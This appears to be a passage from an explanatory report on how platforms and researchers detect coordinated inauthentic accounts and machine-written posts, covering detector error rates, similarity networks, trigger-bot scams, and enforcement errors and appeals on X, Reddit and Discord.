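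These documents were also far longer than posts, with a median of 950 words. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported significantly more false positives for second-language writers only on texts under 300 words. Most social media posts are much shorter than that.

Chambers and Kelley ran a 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is about four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts, and the detector is too old to be a good guide to current ones. Some of the posts date from after 2020, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

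Language makes a bigger difference to how well detectors work. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh as machine-written and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. Even the detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on 17 languages scored only about 0.7 on Chinese and over 0.9 on the others.

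The best commercial tools do much better on long English texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled an entire human-written essay "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. A post that someone wrote and then had a chatbot tidy could easily be labelled "mixed".

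### When a genuine user posts machine text

An account may be genuine even when a detector correctly identifies its text as machine-written. Most of the accounts that Yang and Menczer checked by hand were probably genuine. Zhou and Zhan give the example of a disaster victim who uses a language model to translate a call for help or correct its grammar. A platform that rejected machine-written posts could suppress that call.

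Joos and colleagues distinguish several degrees of help from a language model. A person may use the model only to think of ideas, have it rework a finished draft, let it add a new point, or ask it to write the whole post from a brief instruction. It is hard to say how common each is. Among 544,445 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 with usable English text, they found only 53 in which the user asked for changes to an existing social media post. This is probably an undercount, because their filter was strict.

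Detectors also differ in what they count as an AI-generated post. In *Your AI Text is not Mine*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded every edit and prompt while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most with a language model's help. They found that detectors often did well under one definition of "AI-generated" and poorly under another. One definition might include any text with enough machine-written words, while another might include only uses that a particular policy forbids.

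A moderator therefore has to know which rule a post might break. If a forum bans machine-written text, the wording is relevant evidence, though usually weak for one short post. If it bans inauthentic accounts, like those in the Zurich experiment, the moderator needs evidence about who controls the account and whether its stated identity is true. Text can contribute to that evidence, as in TRACE-Bot, where Wang and colleagues combine it with the account's profile and behaviour. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detectors for automatic bans and say that a person should review any penalty.

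## How groups of linked accounts are found

One post rarely reveals who controls an account, but comparing the account with others may show it. People who don't know each other mostly act independently, so accounts that keep doing the same unusual things are probably connected. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general procedure that later researchers have built on.

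### From shared habits to clusters

The researcher first chooses a trace, a recorded action that two accounts can have in common, such as sharing a link, reposting a particular post, using certain words or posting in a certain half-hour. The choice depends on the suspected scheme. In one of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues looked for people who talk up a cryptocurrency they own and then sell it. This scheme needs many apparent buyers at once, so they used the time of posting as the trace.

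Each account then becomes a list of numbers, one for every link (or repost, or time slot) in the data. Each number is usually how often the account used that link, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer links. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 has a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by 10 has a weight of 6.9.

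The usual measure of how alike two lists are is cosine similarity. To calculate it, multiply the two accounts' numbers for each link, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√(Σ aⱼ²) × √(Σ bⱼ²))

The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they used the same links in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each post three links once: the popular link above and two of the rare ones. Their similarity is 0.01 if they have only the popular link in common, and 0.51 if they also have one rare link in common.

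The researcher then keeps only the most similar pairs of accounts and connects each pair with a line to form a network. In the cryptocurrency study, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of pairs. A cluster is a set of accounts that these lines connect, directly or through other accounts, so two accounts can be in the same cluster even if they never did the same thing. The cryptocurrency clusters included apparent price manipulation, but also ordinary spam and advertising.

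This procedure can find accounts that look normal when judged individually. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could compare their results with bot scores, most of the linked accounts had human-like scores.

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested such methods on accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE (treated as one group), Iran, Russia, and Venezuela. They compared these accounts with genuine users who had discussed the same subjects at the same time. They tried five traces: reposting the same tweets, reposting the same accounts within seconds, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, and posting similar text. With thresholds from earlier research, no single trace had an average AUC above 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

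One reason is that campaigns leave different traces. The network of shared links included 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the network of shared reposts included 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks and ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account that resembles many other well-connected accounts. An account that moderately resembles 200 others can rank above one that closely resembles a single account. This method raised the average AUC to 0.83. Twitter has not fully explained how it identified the campaign accounts. If it used similar patterns, the test was easier than finding an unknown campaign would be.

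### Coincidences among a million accounts

Suppose two accounts each post in 10 of 1,000 time slots, and 6 of those slots are the same. Without weights, their cosine similarity is 6 / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. If both had chosen their slots at random, the probability of six matches would be

C(10, 6) × C(990, 4) / C(1000, 10) ≈ 0.00000000003

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top line counts the ways the second account can pick six of the first account's ten slots and four of the other 990. The bottom line counts all the ways it can pick ten slots. The probability is about 3 in 100 billion, and including seven or more matches barely changes it.

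A match this close would be strong evidence against two accounts that somebody already had a reason to compare. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a researcher who searches every pair and reports the best matches would find around 16 this close by chance.

Real users produce far more matches, even if they have never heard of one another, because they don't choose their slots at random. If each slot is half an hour long, as in the cryptocurrency study, 1,000 slots cover about three weeks. If everybody posts during the same seven hours of the day, they share only about 300 of those slots. The probability of at least six matches then rises to about 4 in 100 million for any given pair, and about 22,000 pairs have that many. If all million people post only around the same football matches and television debates, and these fill 100 slots, about 16 million pairs have at least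 six matches.

A fixed similarity threshold also treats busy and quiet accounts alike, though busy accounts overlap more by chance. Silva and colleagues address this by estimating how similar two accounts would be by chance. They reassign hashtags at random while keeping each account's level of activity and each hashtag's popularity. The typical chance similarity is about 0.2 for two accounts with 10 hashtag uses each, and above 0.9 for two with 500 each. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had the same similarity, about 0.74, but fewer than 1% of random reassignments produced a score that high for the quieter pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair.

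This correction does not account for shared interests or events, so supporters of the same team can still look coordinated. Across nine campaigns, the best version of the method averaged an AUC of 0.75. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan campaign but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, so it usually ranked genuine users there as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts.

A study that includes no genuine users can report links between accounts that disappear once genuine users are added for comparison. An earlier study had reported that influence accounts from thirteen states interacted strategically. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the comparison with genuine users as a baseline, and none of their 197 tests found a statistically significant link between two states. Accounts tied to Qatar had looked connected through reposts to accounts tied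 to Egypt and the UAE, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. The states may still have cooperated, but the earlier finding is no longer evidence that they did.

### When a language model rewrites every post

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use language models to paraphrase their messages, and suggested looking for repeated hashtags instead. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested what happens when a model writes the posts. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly in English and Russian, that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to the dataset, without posting anything to Telegram. Each fake channel mixed the campaign's message with ten unrelated posts a day. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which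 channels belonged to a campaign.

Each of the older methods worked only when the campaign left the trace that method was designed to detect. Searching for identical text found copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance when each channel had its own paraphrase. Searching for simultaneous posts had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and about 0.5 when they did not. Searching for shared links helped only if the campaign used them.

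Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. A model converts each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in Russian and the other English. The detector counts close matches between each pair of channels and adjusts for how much they post. It separated every campaign that pushed its message four times a day per channel from the genuine channels, with an AUC of 1.00.

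In quieter campaigns, where each channel posted one vague claim a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrased messages and 0.87 for messages in each channel's own style. But on average, at most one of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The genuine channels that most resembled each other ranked higher.

To catch 80% of the channels in the harder of these two campaigns, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels. It wrongly flagged about 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian ones, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared words instead of meanings flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war. Eight channels is a small sample, but the political slant of the errors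 clearly depends on the method.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also replaced most of the genuine channels with simulated ones run by a language model. The meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6 because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. Campaigns may therefore become harder to spot as more genuine users write with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates this effect, since one model wrote everything, whereas real people use different models and start with their own ideas.

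Other traces can reveal linked accounts when their wording does not. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied similarity networks to 793,000 TikTok videos about the 2024 American election. Synchronised posting, repeated hashtag sequences and links to the same websites revealed suspicious groups, some of whose members used the same split-screen format or AI-generated voices. Comparing transcripts did not reveal such groups, and neither did looking at who replied to or remixed the same videos, which many genuine users do.

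### Bots that answer trigger words

Researchers can also attract the accounts with bait posts. A trigger bot watches for posts that contain a particular word and replies to whoever wrote them. For example, someone who complains about MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, may get several replies from strangers who recommend a "support" address. *TBTrackerX*, which Akhtar, Masood and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, used this method to study trigger bots on X.

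The researchers started with 30 words that earlier research and news reports had associated with such bots. Nineteen still drew replies, and they kept 10 after removing overlaps. From 1 to 30 March 2024, one account posted every 12 hours with short messages such as "I need help with my metamask account", each containing a single trigger word. The researchers never answered the replies. They collected 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts, along with up to 100 recent replies that each account had sent to other people. The replies to other people had reached more than 84,000 users.

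| Kind of account | Trigger words | Accounts | Contact addresses that two or more accounts promoted | Suspended by the end of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake customer support | metamask, trustwallet, hacked | 1,201 | 194 of 356 | 67% |
| Illicit products | IPTV, shrooms | 724 | 122 of 302 | 57% |
| Fake giveaways and romance | cashapp, sugar daddy | 504 | 8 of 42 | 65% |
| Services classed as benign | logo, graphic designer, essay | 247 | 0 of 121 | 13% |

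The rows add up to slightly more than 2,647, presumably because some accounts answered several kinds of bait. The "benign" row includes people who sell finished essays to students, whom a university might not consider benign.

The shared contact addresses are the best evidence that these accounts worked in groups. Twenty of the fake-support addresses each appeared in replies from at least 10 accounts. No two benign accounts promoted the same address, since a freelance designer, for example, has no reason to advertise another designer's inbox.

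The wording of the replies is weaker evidence. The replies had similar meanings but few words in common. On a scale where 1 means identical, about half the pairs within each group scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for meaning, while up to 95% scored below 0.30 for shared words. But the benign accounts' replies scored just as high for meaning, and Akhtar and colleagues did not compare the replies with unrelated ones. All these accounts were answering nearly the same post, so some similarity was inevitable. A more revealing detail is that 1,031 of the 2,019 fake-support replies had the email address in brackets, which suggests that software inserted it into a template.

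The accounts also differed in their timing. More than 75% of the giveaway accounts had posted at least five replies in a row with no more than 15 seconds between them, while more than 80% of the fake-support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer. A rule against rapid posting would catch most of the giveaway accounts but miss most of the fake-support accounts. Both kinds alternated between bursts of activity and long pauses.

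Many followers of the fake-support accounts appeared to exist only to follow other accounts. They followed a median of nearly 250 accounts and had often posted just once, which may be another reason an account has a single post.

By the end of December 2024, X had suspended 57% to 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the kind of scam. Another 640 still existed, but most of those had stopped posting by August. When the researchers checked again in January 2025, many of the surviving fake-support accounts had lost followers. Akhtar and colleagues think the operators had cut the connections to avoid attention, but X may simply have removed the fake followers.

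It is unclear how many of the accounts used a language model. Two old OpenAI detectors flagged more than 70% of accounts in every group except the giveaway accounts, whose replies were often as short as "DM me". Detectors of that age are unreliable on short posts. In a separate test, the accounts replied in the language of the bait post even when the trigger word was in another language. This is consistent with a language model, but also with machine translation.

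### Accounts that post only once

Timing methods need repeated actions. If a million accounts each post once, in one of 1,000 slots, any two have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the same slot. About 500 million pairs would match by chance, each with a cosine similarity of 1. Looking for crowded slots does not help much. A slot would hold about 1,000 accounts on average, so 200 disposable accounts posting together would raise it to 1,200, but a goal in a popular football match might do the same.

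Researchers therefore exclude accounts with too little activity. Pacheco and colleagues required at least eight posts for their timing study. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts with a relevant repost, hashtag or link, among other conditions. Their nine collections contained 9,822 accounts that platforms had tied to influence campaigns, but only 4,937 met the conditions. The filter excluded about half of the known accounts, and it would exclude a much larger share in a campaign like Doppelgänger, which used single-use accounts.

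Investigators can still use links that don't depend on repeated posting, and creation dates are among the easiest to check. Of the 85 accounts on X that Meta traced to China in 2023, 65 dated from April to September of that year and 22 from May alone, according to Stanford FSI. Real people also join in waves, for instance after a news event, so a shared date is more useful alongside other similarities.

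Some of these come from names and profiles. Nine of the same 85 accounts gave their home as Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people. The chance that a random sample of 85 Americans would include even one resident is about one in a thousand. Twelve accounts in the network posted an almost identical tweet about tariffs, but over six weeks, so a search for simultaneous posts would have missed them.

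Shared handles can also link accounts. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that had used the handle @GullyMN49 within five days in March 2017. Twitter did not allow a suspended account's handle to be reused, but a group could keep a persona going by passing its handle from one account to another.

DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* uses several such links to group just over fifty accounts that accused Qatar of funding campus protests in 2024. Most had handles generated by X, each a name followed by digits. These handles are weak evidence on their own because genuine new users can have them too, but many of the accounts were also created within the same few days and had similar biographies. One biography included "Lover of hockey and the outdoors" and another "Lover of hockey and maple syrup", and both accounts claimed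 to be in Ottawa. Forty-three of the accounts last posted on 28 May 2024.

Websites often provide stronger evidence because an operator has to send readers somewhere. At least twelve of the fifty accounts promoted the Good Samaritan website, which Meta and OpenAI had connected to Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Three shared another of the firm's sites. DFRLab says only that the new accounts may be connected to Stoic's earlier network, since anyone can post a link to a public website. Evidence of who controls a site, such as private registration details shared by two supposedly independent sites, is stronger than a link to it.

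Fraudsters also need a way to collect money, so even if a scam uses hundreds of disposable accounts, they may all lead to the same payment account or, as in the trigger-bot study, the same email address. Some of the TikTok groups promoted the same fundraising or sales platforms. An outsider can usually learn little from a payment account, but the company that runs it may know who owns it. The useful evidence is that the accounts hide their connection to whoever receives the money, since many genuine people also share a charity's donation page.

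### Fans and activists

People who organise openly leave the same traces as a covert campaign. Suppose 300 fans of a singer agree in a group chat to post the same hashtags and link at midnight on the day an album comes out. They would form a dense cluster when accounts are grouped by timing, hashtags and links, although each fan runs one genuine account.

Pacheco and colleagues searched for accounts that posted identical hashtag sequences around the 2018 American elections. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts whose posts matched because an app called Backfire Trump wrote them, sending the president a message whenever somebody died from gun violence. Many of the accounts probably belonged to gun control supporters who had signed up, though the network alone is not enough to confirm this. In their case study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, 315 accounts that posted the same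 images formed three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

The researchers acknowledge that their method finds coordination but does not show whether it is honest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports good results in finding coordination but only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that legitimate community activity made classifiers less accurate. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster.

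A stricter threshold reduces these errors but does not remove them. Luceri and colleagues found one with a precision above 99% on the Twitter campaigns, but about 6% of the accounts in their data belonged to a campaign. If one in 1,000 did, the same threshold would have a precision of about 62%. The genuine accounts it flagged would probably come in groups, because the method flags accounts for resembling one another. A single mistake could therefore affect an entire fan club or protest group.

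## What platforms do to suspected accounts, and their mistakes

The harm from such a mistake depends on what the platform does with the accounts it flags. Under its *Authenticity* policy, X can respond with anything from a puzzle to permanent suspension, depending on how severe the violation is and whether the account has broken the rules before. The same response can have little effect on an operator and seriously harm a genuine user, or the reverse.

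### Labels and lost income

A label leaves an account open but tells readers that it is automated. This makes an account that poses as a person useless, but does no harm to a weather bot. When Reddit introduced its [App] labels in March 2026, it did not rely only on developers to register their bots, but also notified accounts that it had itself identified as automated, according to Help Net Security.

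Wrongly labelling an account as automated can harm a genuine user. PPC Land (2026) describes a volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand. Reddit could label that account an app, and other users might then dismiss the moderator's comments. Reddit encourages people to keep their automation on a separate account.

In November 2026, X was testing software that tries to detect and label posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Since detectors often misjudge short posts, some people will probably get the label on posts they wrote themselves. Others will be labelled correctly because they used a chatbot to translate or tidy a post. If many genuine accounts carry the label, readers may learn to ignore it, and it would then do little harm to someone running inauthentic accounts.

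X can also stop paying an account. In July it began using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme, as Hutchinson reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026). This removes the motive of operators who post for X's payments but does not affect those whose money comes from elsewhere. A writer whom Grok misjudges loses the payments but keeps the account and its followers.

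### Slower posting and proof of a person

X can refuse a post and ask the user to try again later. Cubbins (2026) reports that in May many genuine users received an error message saying their request "looks like it might be automated". Some had held their accounts for years, and one poster thought the most active accounts were most likely to get it. The message is more than a decade old, but far more people were now getting it.

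A limit on posting speed hinders an operator who posts heavily from a few accounts but has almost no effect on one with thousands of disposable accounts that post once each. A genuine user usually loses a few hours, which can mean missing the whole conversation during a football match or an election debate.

X can also lock an account until its owner solves a puzzle or provides a phone number. Most people already have a phone, so this takes them a minute or two, although someone hiding from a government or a violent partner may not want to give their number. Operators have to buy numbers, and one that would pass X's sign-up check cost 31 US cents on 15 October 2026, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). That is about twenty times the account price of 1.3 euro cents assumed earlier. A number for TikTok cost less than one cent, so the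 same check would add very little to an operator's costs there.

According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit asks some suspected accounts to prove that a person is present and may restrict those that fail. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called these requests "rare". The first methods were Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

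PPC Land notes that passkeys show that somebody probably performed a physical action, but not that different people control different accounts. If each check took ten seconds, one person could clear 500 accounts in about 83 minutes. Reddit was also considering World ID, which uses biometric data to establish that someone is a unique individual without recording a name. An operator would find this check much harder to pass 500 times, but a wrongly flagged user would have to submit to a biometric scan to keep a pseudonymous account. Reddit's least preferred option is a government ID check, done by a third party and only where the law requires it. Several users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory.

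Even a perfect check for a human would show only that a person is there. Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts would have passed, because a researcher was behind each one. This is probably right, since a researcher already approved every comment and could have tapped a sensor too. The accounts deceived people by using invented identities, which a passkey does not test.

X introduced a similar "liveness check" in October for accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to the company, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) also describes it as a test for suspect profiles. Six days after Hutchinson's article, Spiegel, a Japanese blogger who had run the same site for over ten years, announced in *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します* (2026) that they were giving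 up on X because it had not recognised them as human. One case is little evidence of how often genuine people fail, but it shows that a long public record elsewhere may not help them.

### Hiding posts and removing them

Visibility restriction leaves an account open but reduces how many people see its posts. X can keep posts out of search results, trends and recommendations, drop them from timelines, or show them only on the author's profile. It can also move replies further down a thread. That would greatly limit the reach of an account like those in the Clemson network, which posted only replies.

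An operator who doesn't know about the restriction may keep posting to almost nobody and see no need to replace the account, whereas an operator whose account is suspended knows at once. Language models have reduced this advantage of restriction because wasted posts cost so little. An operator who watches view counts will also notice the drop.

A genuine user with 80 followers who is shadowbanned may conclude that nobody liked their posts. They can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, which is one reason EU law requires platforms to explain restrictions to users.

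Removing a post is a mild penalty for a person with a long history on a site, but it is as bad as suspension for a disposable account that existed to publish that post. Reddit also cancels votes that it judges inauthentic, which undoes the work of accounts used to push a post upwards. A genuine user whose vote Reddit cancels by mistake loses very little.

### Suspension and linked accounts

When a platform suspends an account, the operator has to buy another and loses whatever audience the old one had. In the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI described in February, the ChatGPT user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The campaign continued. Most of the posts OpenAI could find had no engagement, although those it couldn't find may have done better.

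Justin Diego, a celebrity news influencer, had a private X account that he used to bookmark adult videos, and he never posted from it. X suspended it in April, according to Wired's *X's Big Bot Purge*. From outside, a private account that never posts is hard to tell from a dormant bot. Users like him lost collections they had built up over years.

X also forbids suspended users from opening a replacement account or repurposing an old one, as *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) warned Japanese readers during the April suspensions. This mostly restrains people who want to follow the rules. An operator who has already broken several rules can open another account, while a wrongly suspended user has to wait for an appeal.

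Suspending linked accounts hurts operators most. In February, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned about accounts with no human tapping the screen, and his warning also covered all associated accounts, "even if you're just experimenting". Social Media Today also quotes him advising people building AI agents to wait or to use the official API, which X provides for other companies' software. Whether an account uses the API probably determines whether X allows it to be automated, since X still permits labelled weather bots that use it.

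An operator who has registered 50 accounts with the same phone could lose all of them through one careless reply. Avoiding that risk means paying for separate numbers and devices. But X lets social media managers run accounts for clients, so a mistake about one of a manager's accounts could close the accounts of several innocent businesses. Bier did not explain in that remark what makes two accounts "associated". When the violation is using several accounts, X may instead let the owner choose one to keep.

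Platforms can also follow links between accounts to find ones that have not yet done anything noticeable. In August X said it had taken down a Chinese farm of 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026). A search for those posts alone would have found only one in a thousand of the accounts. In October X suspended another 13,000 accounts that it alleged were linked to Iran, China and Russia, as Sunil reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026).

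### X's sweeps in April and July

Large numbers of accounts began to vanish from X around 3 April 2026, and the disappearances peaked on 5 April. Users noticed sudden drops in their follower counts. On 9 April Bier wrote that X was suspending 208 bots a minute and that the number was growing. That is about 300,000 a day, but he did not say how long the rate lasted, so the total can't be calculated.

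Japan seems to have been a main target. Bier had said on 28 March that it had more reply spam than any other country and that foreign groups were targeting it to earn money from X. *A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026) suggests that X's automatic translation had made Japanese accounts easier to target from abroad. This is plausible, but X had not confirmed the cause of the wave. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale* points out that X also had not published how many of the accounts were bots and how many belonged to people.

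In July X removed what Bier described as 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 25 July 2026). At April's rate of suspensions, X would have suspended that many in under three and a half hours. Bier added that most of the accounts had posted bland commentary about AI to gain followers and then attract paid promotion from AI companies. Removal from X's revenue sharing would not have hurt them, because they were hoping for money from those companies.

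Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects Bier's posts from the following day. In one, he wrote that a single spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous method. He also wrote that X usually takes 12 to 18 hours to respond.

Forty changes in six months is about one every four or five days. If X had blocked every method within 12 to 18 hours, the spammer's methods would have worked for 20 to 30 of about 180 days. The real total is probably higher, because Bier was describing X's speed in July and suggested that it had improved, and because the 40 includes only the methods that X noticed. All of this rests on Bier's word, and in the posts that Search Engine Journal quotes he did not say how X recognised the chatbots or how many owners had appealed.

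### Why removals come in waves

A platform can remove accounts in a wave without planning to. If it runs a new detection rule over all existing accounts, it will find in one day accounts that accumulated over months. X's July sweep looks like an example, since Bier presented all 42,000 accounts as one discovery.

A platform may also have reasons to delay suspensions. Suspending an account immediately after an action shows the operator which action to avoid next time. If the platform waits and then closes a hundred accounts that did many different things, the operator learns much less. Waiting also gives investigators time to trace connections, as X must have done before it linked 200,000 accounts to 200 posters.

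While a platform delays removing accounts, people go on seeing the posts, or losing money if the accounts belong to a scam. Bier publicly favoured acting quickly over waiting. Reddit also emphasised speed in July, saying that less than five seconds now pass between detection and enforcement, although it reported this alongside measures against hateful and violent text. An outsider usually can't tell whether a delay is deliberate. For example, X left most of the 90 accounts that Meta had named untouched for months, and it could have been investigating them or ignoring them.

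Acting on many accounts at once also makes a faulty rule more damaging, because it can hit thousands of people before anyone complains.

### What Reddit's figures count

Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before any user has seen them. This is a long-standing average, and PPC Land corrected an article that had presented it as an escalation. In July Reddit said it also blocks 23 million spam views, catches about 25,000 posts and comments, and revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes each day. It said language models had found coordinated behaviour that its older systems missed.

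These counts measure different things. Reddit's daily figures work out to four removed accounts for every post or comment it catches, which makes sense if, as it says, it stops many accounts before they post. PPC Land explains that a "spam view" is a view that would have happened if Reddit had not intercepted the content, so the 23 million must be an estimate. If it refers to the same 25,000 posts and comments, each would have had about 920 views, which seems high for a typical spam comment, so the two figures may cover different content.

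News reports also disagree about the details. PPC Land gives "up to" 23 million views, while Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) gives "more than" that number. Reddit said users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Hutchinson describes this as a change over a year, whereas Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months.

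Global Dating Insights reports that Reddit cut false positives by more than 40%, but Engadget gives the same percentage as the fall in users' exposure to harmful content. Even if Global Dating Insights is correct, a cut of that size could leave a few errors a day or thousands. Engadget doesn't report how many accounts Reddit asked to verify themselves, how many failed, or how many removals Reddit reversed.

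### The March filter error and appeals

In early March 2026 X suspended many accounts for "inauthentic behaviors". Their owners protested on Reddit and X, and some said they had only liked, reposted or scrolled through posts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 14 March that Bier had blamed a new spam filter, saying that it had wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours and that X had restored 99% of them. Japanese users called the episode the "spring BAN wave", according to *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026).

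Bier gave a percentage but no total. If the filter had flagged 100,000 accounts, 1,000 would still have been closed. The figure also covers only the accounts that X traced to this fault. One user said X had suspended their account, which had 249,000 followers, more than four months earlier. That suspension must have begun by November 2025, so a 12-hour error in March can't explain it.

Users described the appeals as useless. Rejections arrived seconds after they appealed, so probably nobody had read the appeals. X's notices cited violations such as "indiscriminate following" without saying what the account had done, which left users with nothing specific to rebut. Some received an email saying X had restored their account but still couldn't get in. In an April follow-up, PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that people had spent days or weeks appealing suspensions that X was quietly reversing anyway.

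These reports come from people with a grievance, and some of them may have broken the rules. But X admitted the error, which confirms their central complaint. Appeals can also work. During the July sweep, one user asked for a review of a spam notice and got the account back about 12 hours later.

A platform can't restore everyone who appeals, since operators can appeal too. Suppose X suspends 900 bots and 100 people. If 80 of the people appeal and operators appeal for 90 of the bots, people make up 47% of the appeals, compared with 10% of the suspensions. Filing an appeal is then quite good evidence that an account is genuine. If a language model writes an appeal for every bot, the people's share of appeals falls to 8% and reviewers have far more to read, so wrongful suspensions become harder to correct.

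Complaints about X continued after March. A new surge of suspensions for inauthenticity began at about 8:30 a.m. Japanese time on 3 September, according to Funaki (2026), in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*. Many reports came from people who use X to swap merchandise. Their accounts may resemble spam because traders often post similar lists of items and reply to strangers. X made no announcement, and Funaki guessed that it had updated its detection system. X lifted some suspensions after a while.

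A fault in Discord's automatic moderation also led it to ban over 8,000 accounts between May and July 2026, according to OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). The system mistook images with a grid pattern, such as chessboards and spreadsheets, for harmful content, and the cases bypassed human review. The fault concerned images rather than bots, but it lasted far longer than X's 12-hour error.

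### False reports as a weapon

People can also cause a wrongful restriction deliberately. X's policy forbids sending duplicate or false reports in large numbers, and organising others to do so in order to get an account restricted. It allows reports sent by hand and in good faith.

OpenAI's February report describes what may be a serious case of a platform restricting a real user. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote about efforts to silence Hui Bo, who posts on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. The user also claimed that operators had created dozens of accounts resembling Hui's, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. The user said that X had restricted Hui's account as a result.

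OpenAI's investigators could see from outside that a restriction notice did cover Hui's account on 29 November 2025. The account had 11,055 followers and a blue checkmark. A search for his name brought up other accounts with his name and profile picture, but not the real one. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the reports, or how.

The notice is consistent with the claim but could have had another cause. According to its help pages, X may place a notice on an account because of the account's settings, because it is waiting for the owner to comply with a rule, or because it has detected unusual activity. Hui's angry replies may also have broken a rule, in which case X could have restricted him without thousands of reports. The user also had a motive to exaggerate, since the claims appeared in status reports on the unit's work. X could check its records of who reported Hui and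 when.

If the story is true, the method is clever because some of the reports would have been accurate. A reviewer looking at one of Hui's replies might find real abuse in it and would not see that an operator had provoked it. Relying on the number of reports would worsen the problem, since operators with enough accounts can file as many as they want.

According to the same user, the operation claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account on X and to have filed false reports. The user suggested that some of the operation's false reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The pro-Taiwan account and Hui's were both still active on 30 November. The user also reported a Chinese official as saying that operators had given a platform forged American county court documents to try to get a takedown, but had not completed the attempt. The user claimed that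 the wider campaign had brought down dissidents' accounts, which OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove.

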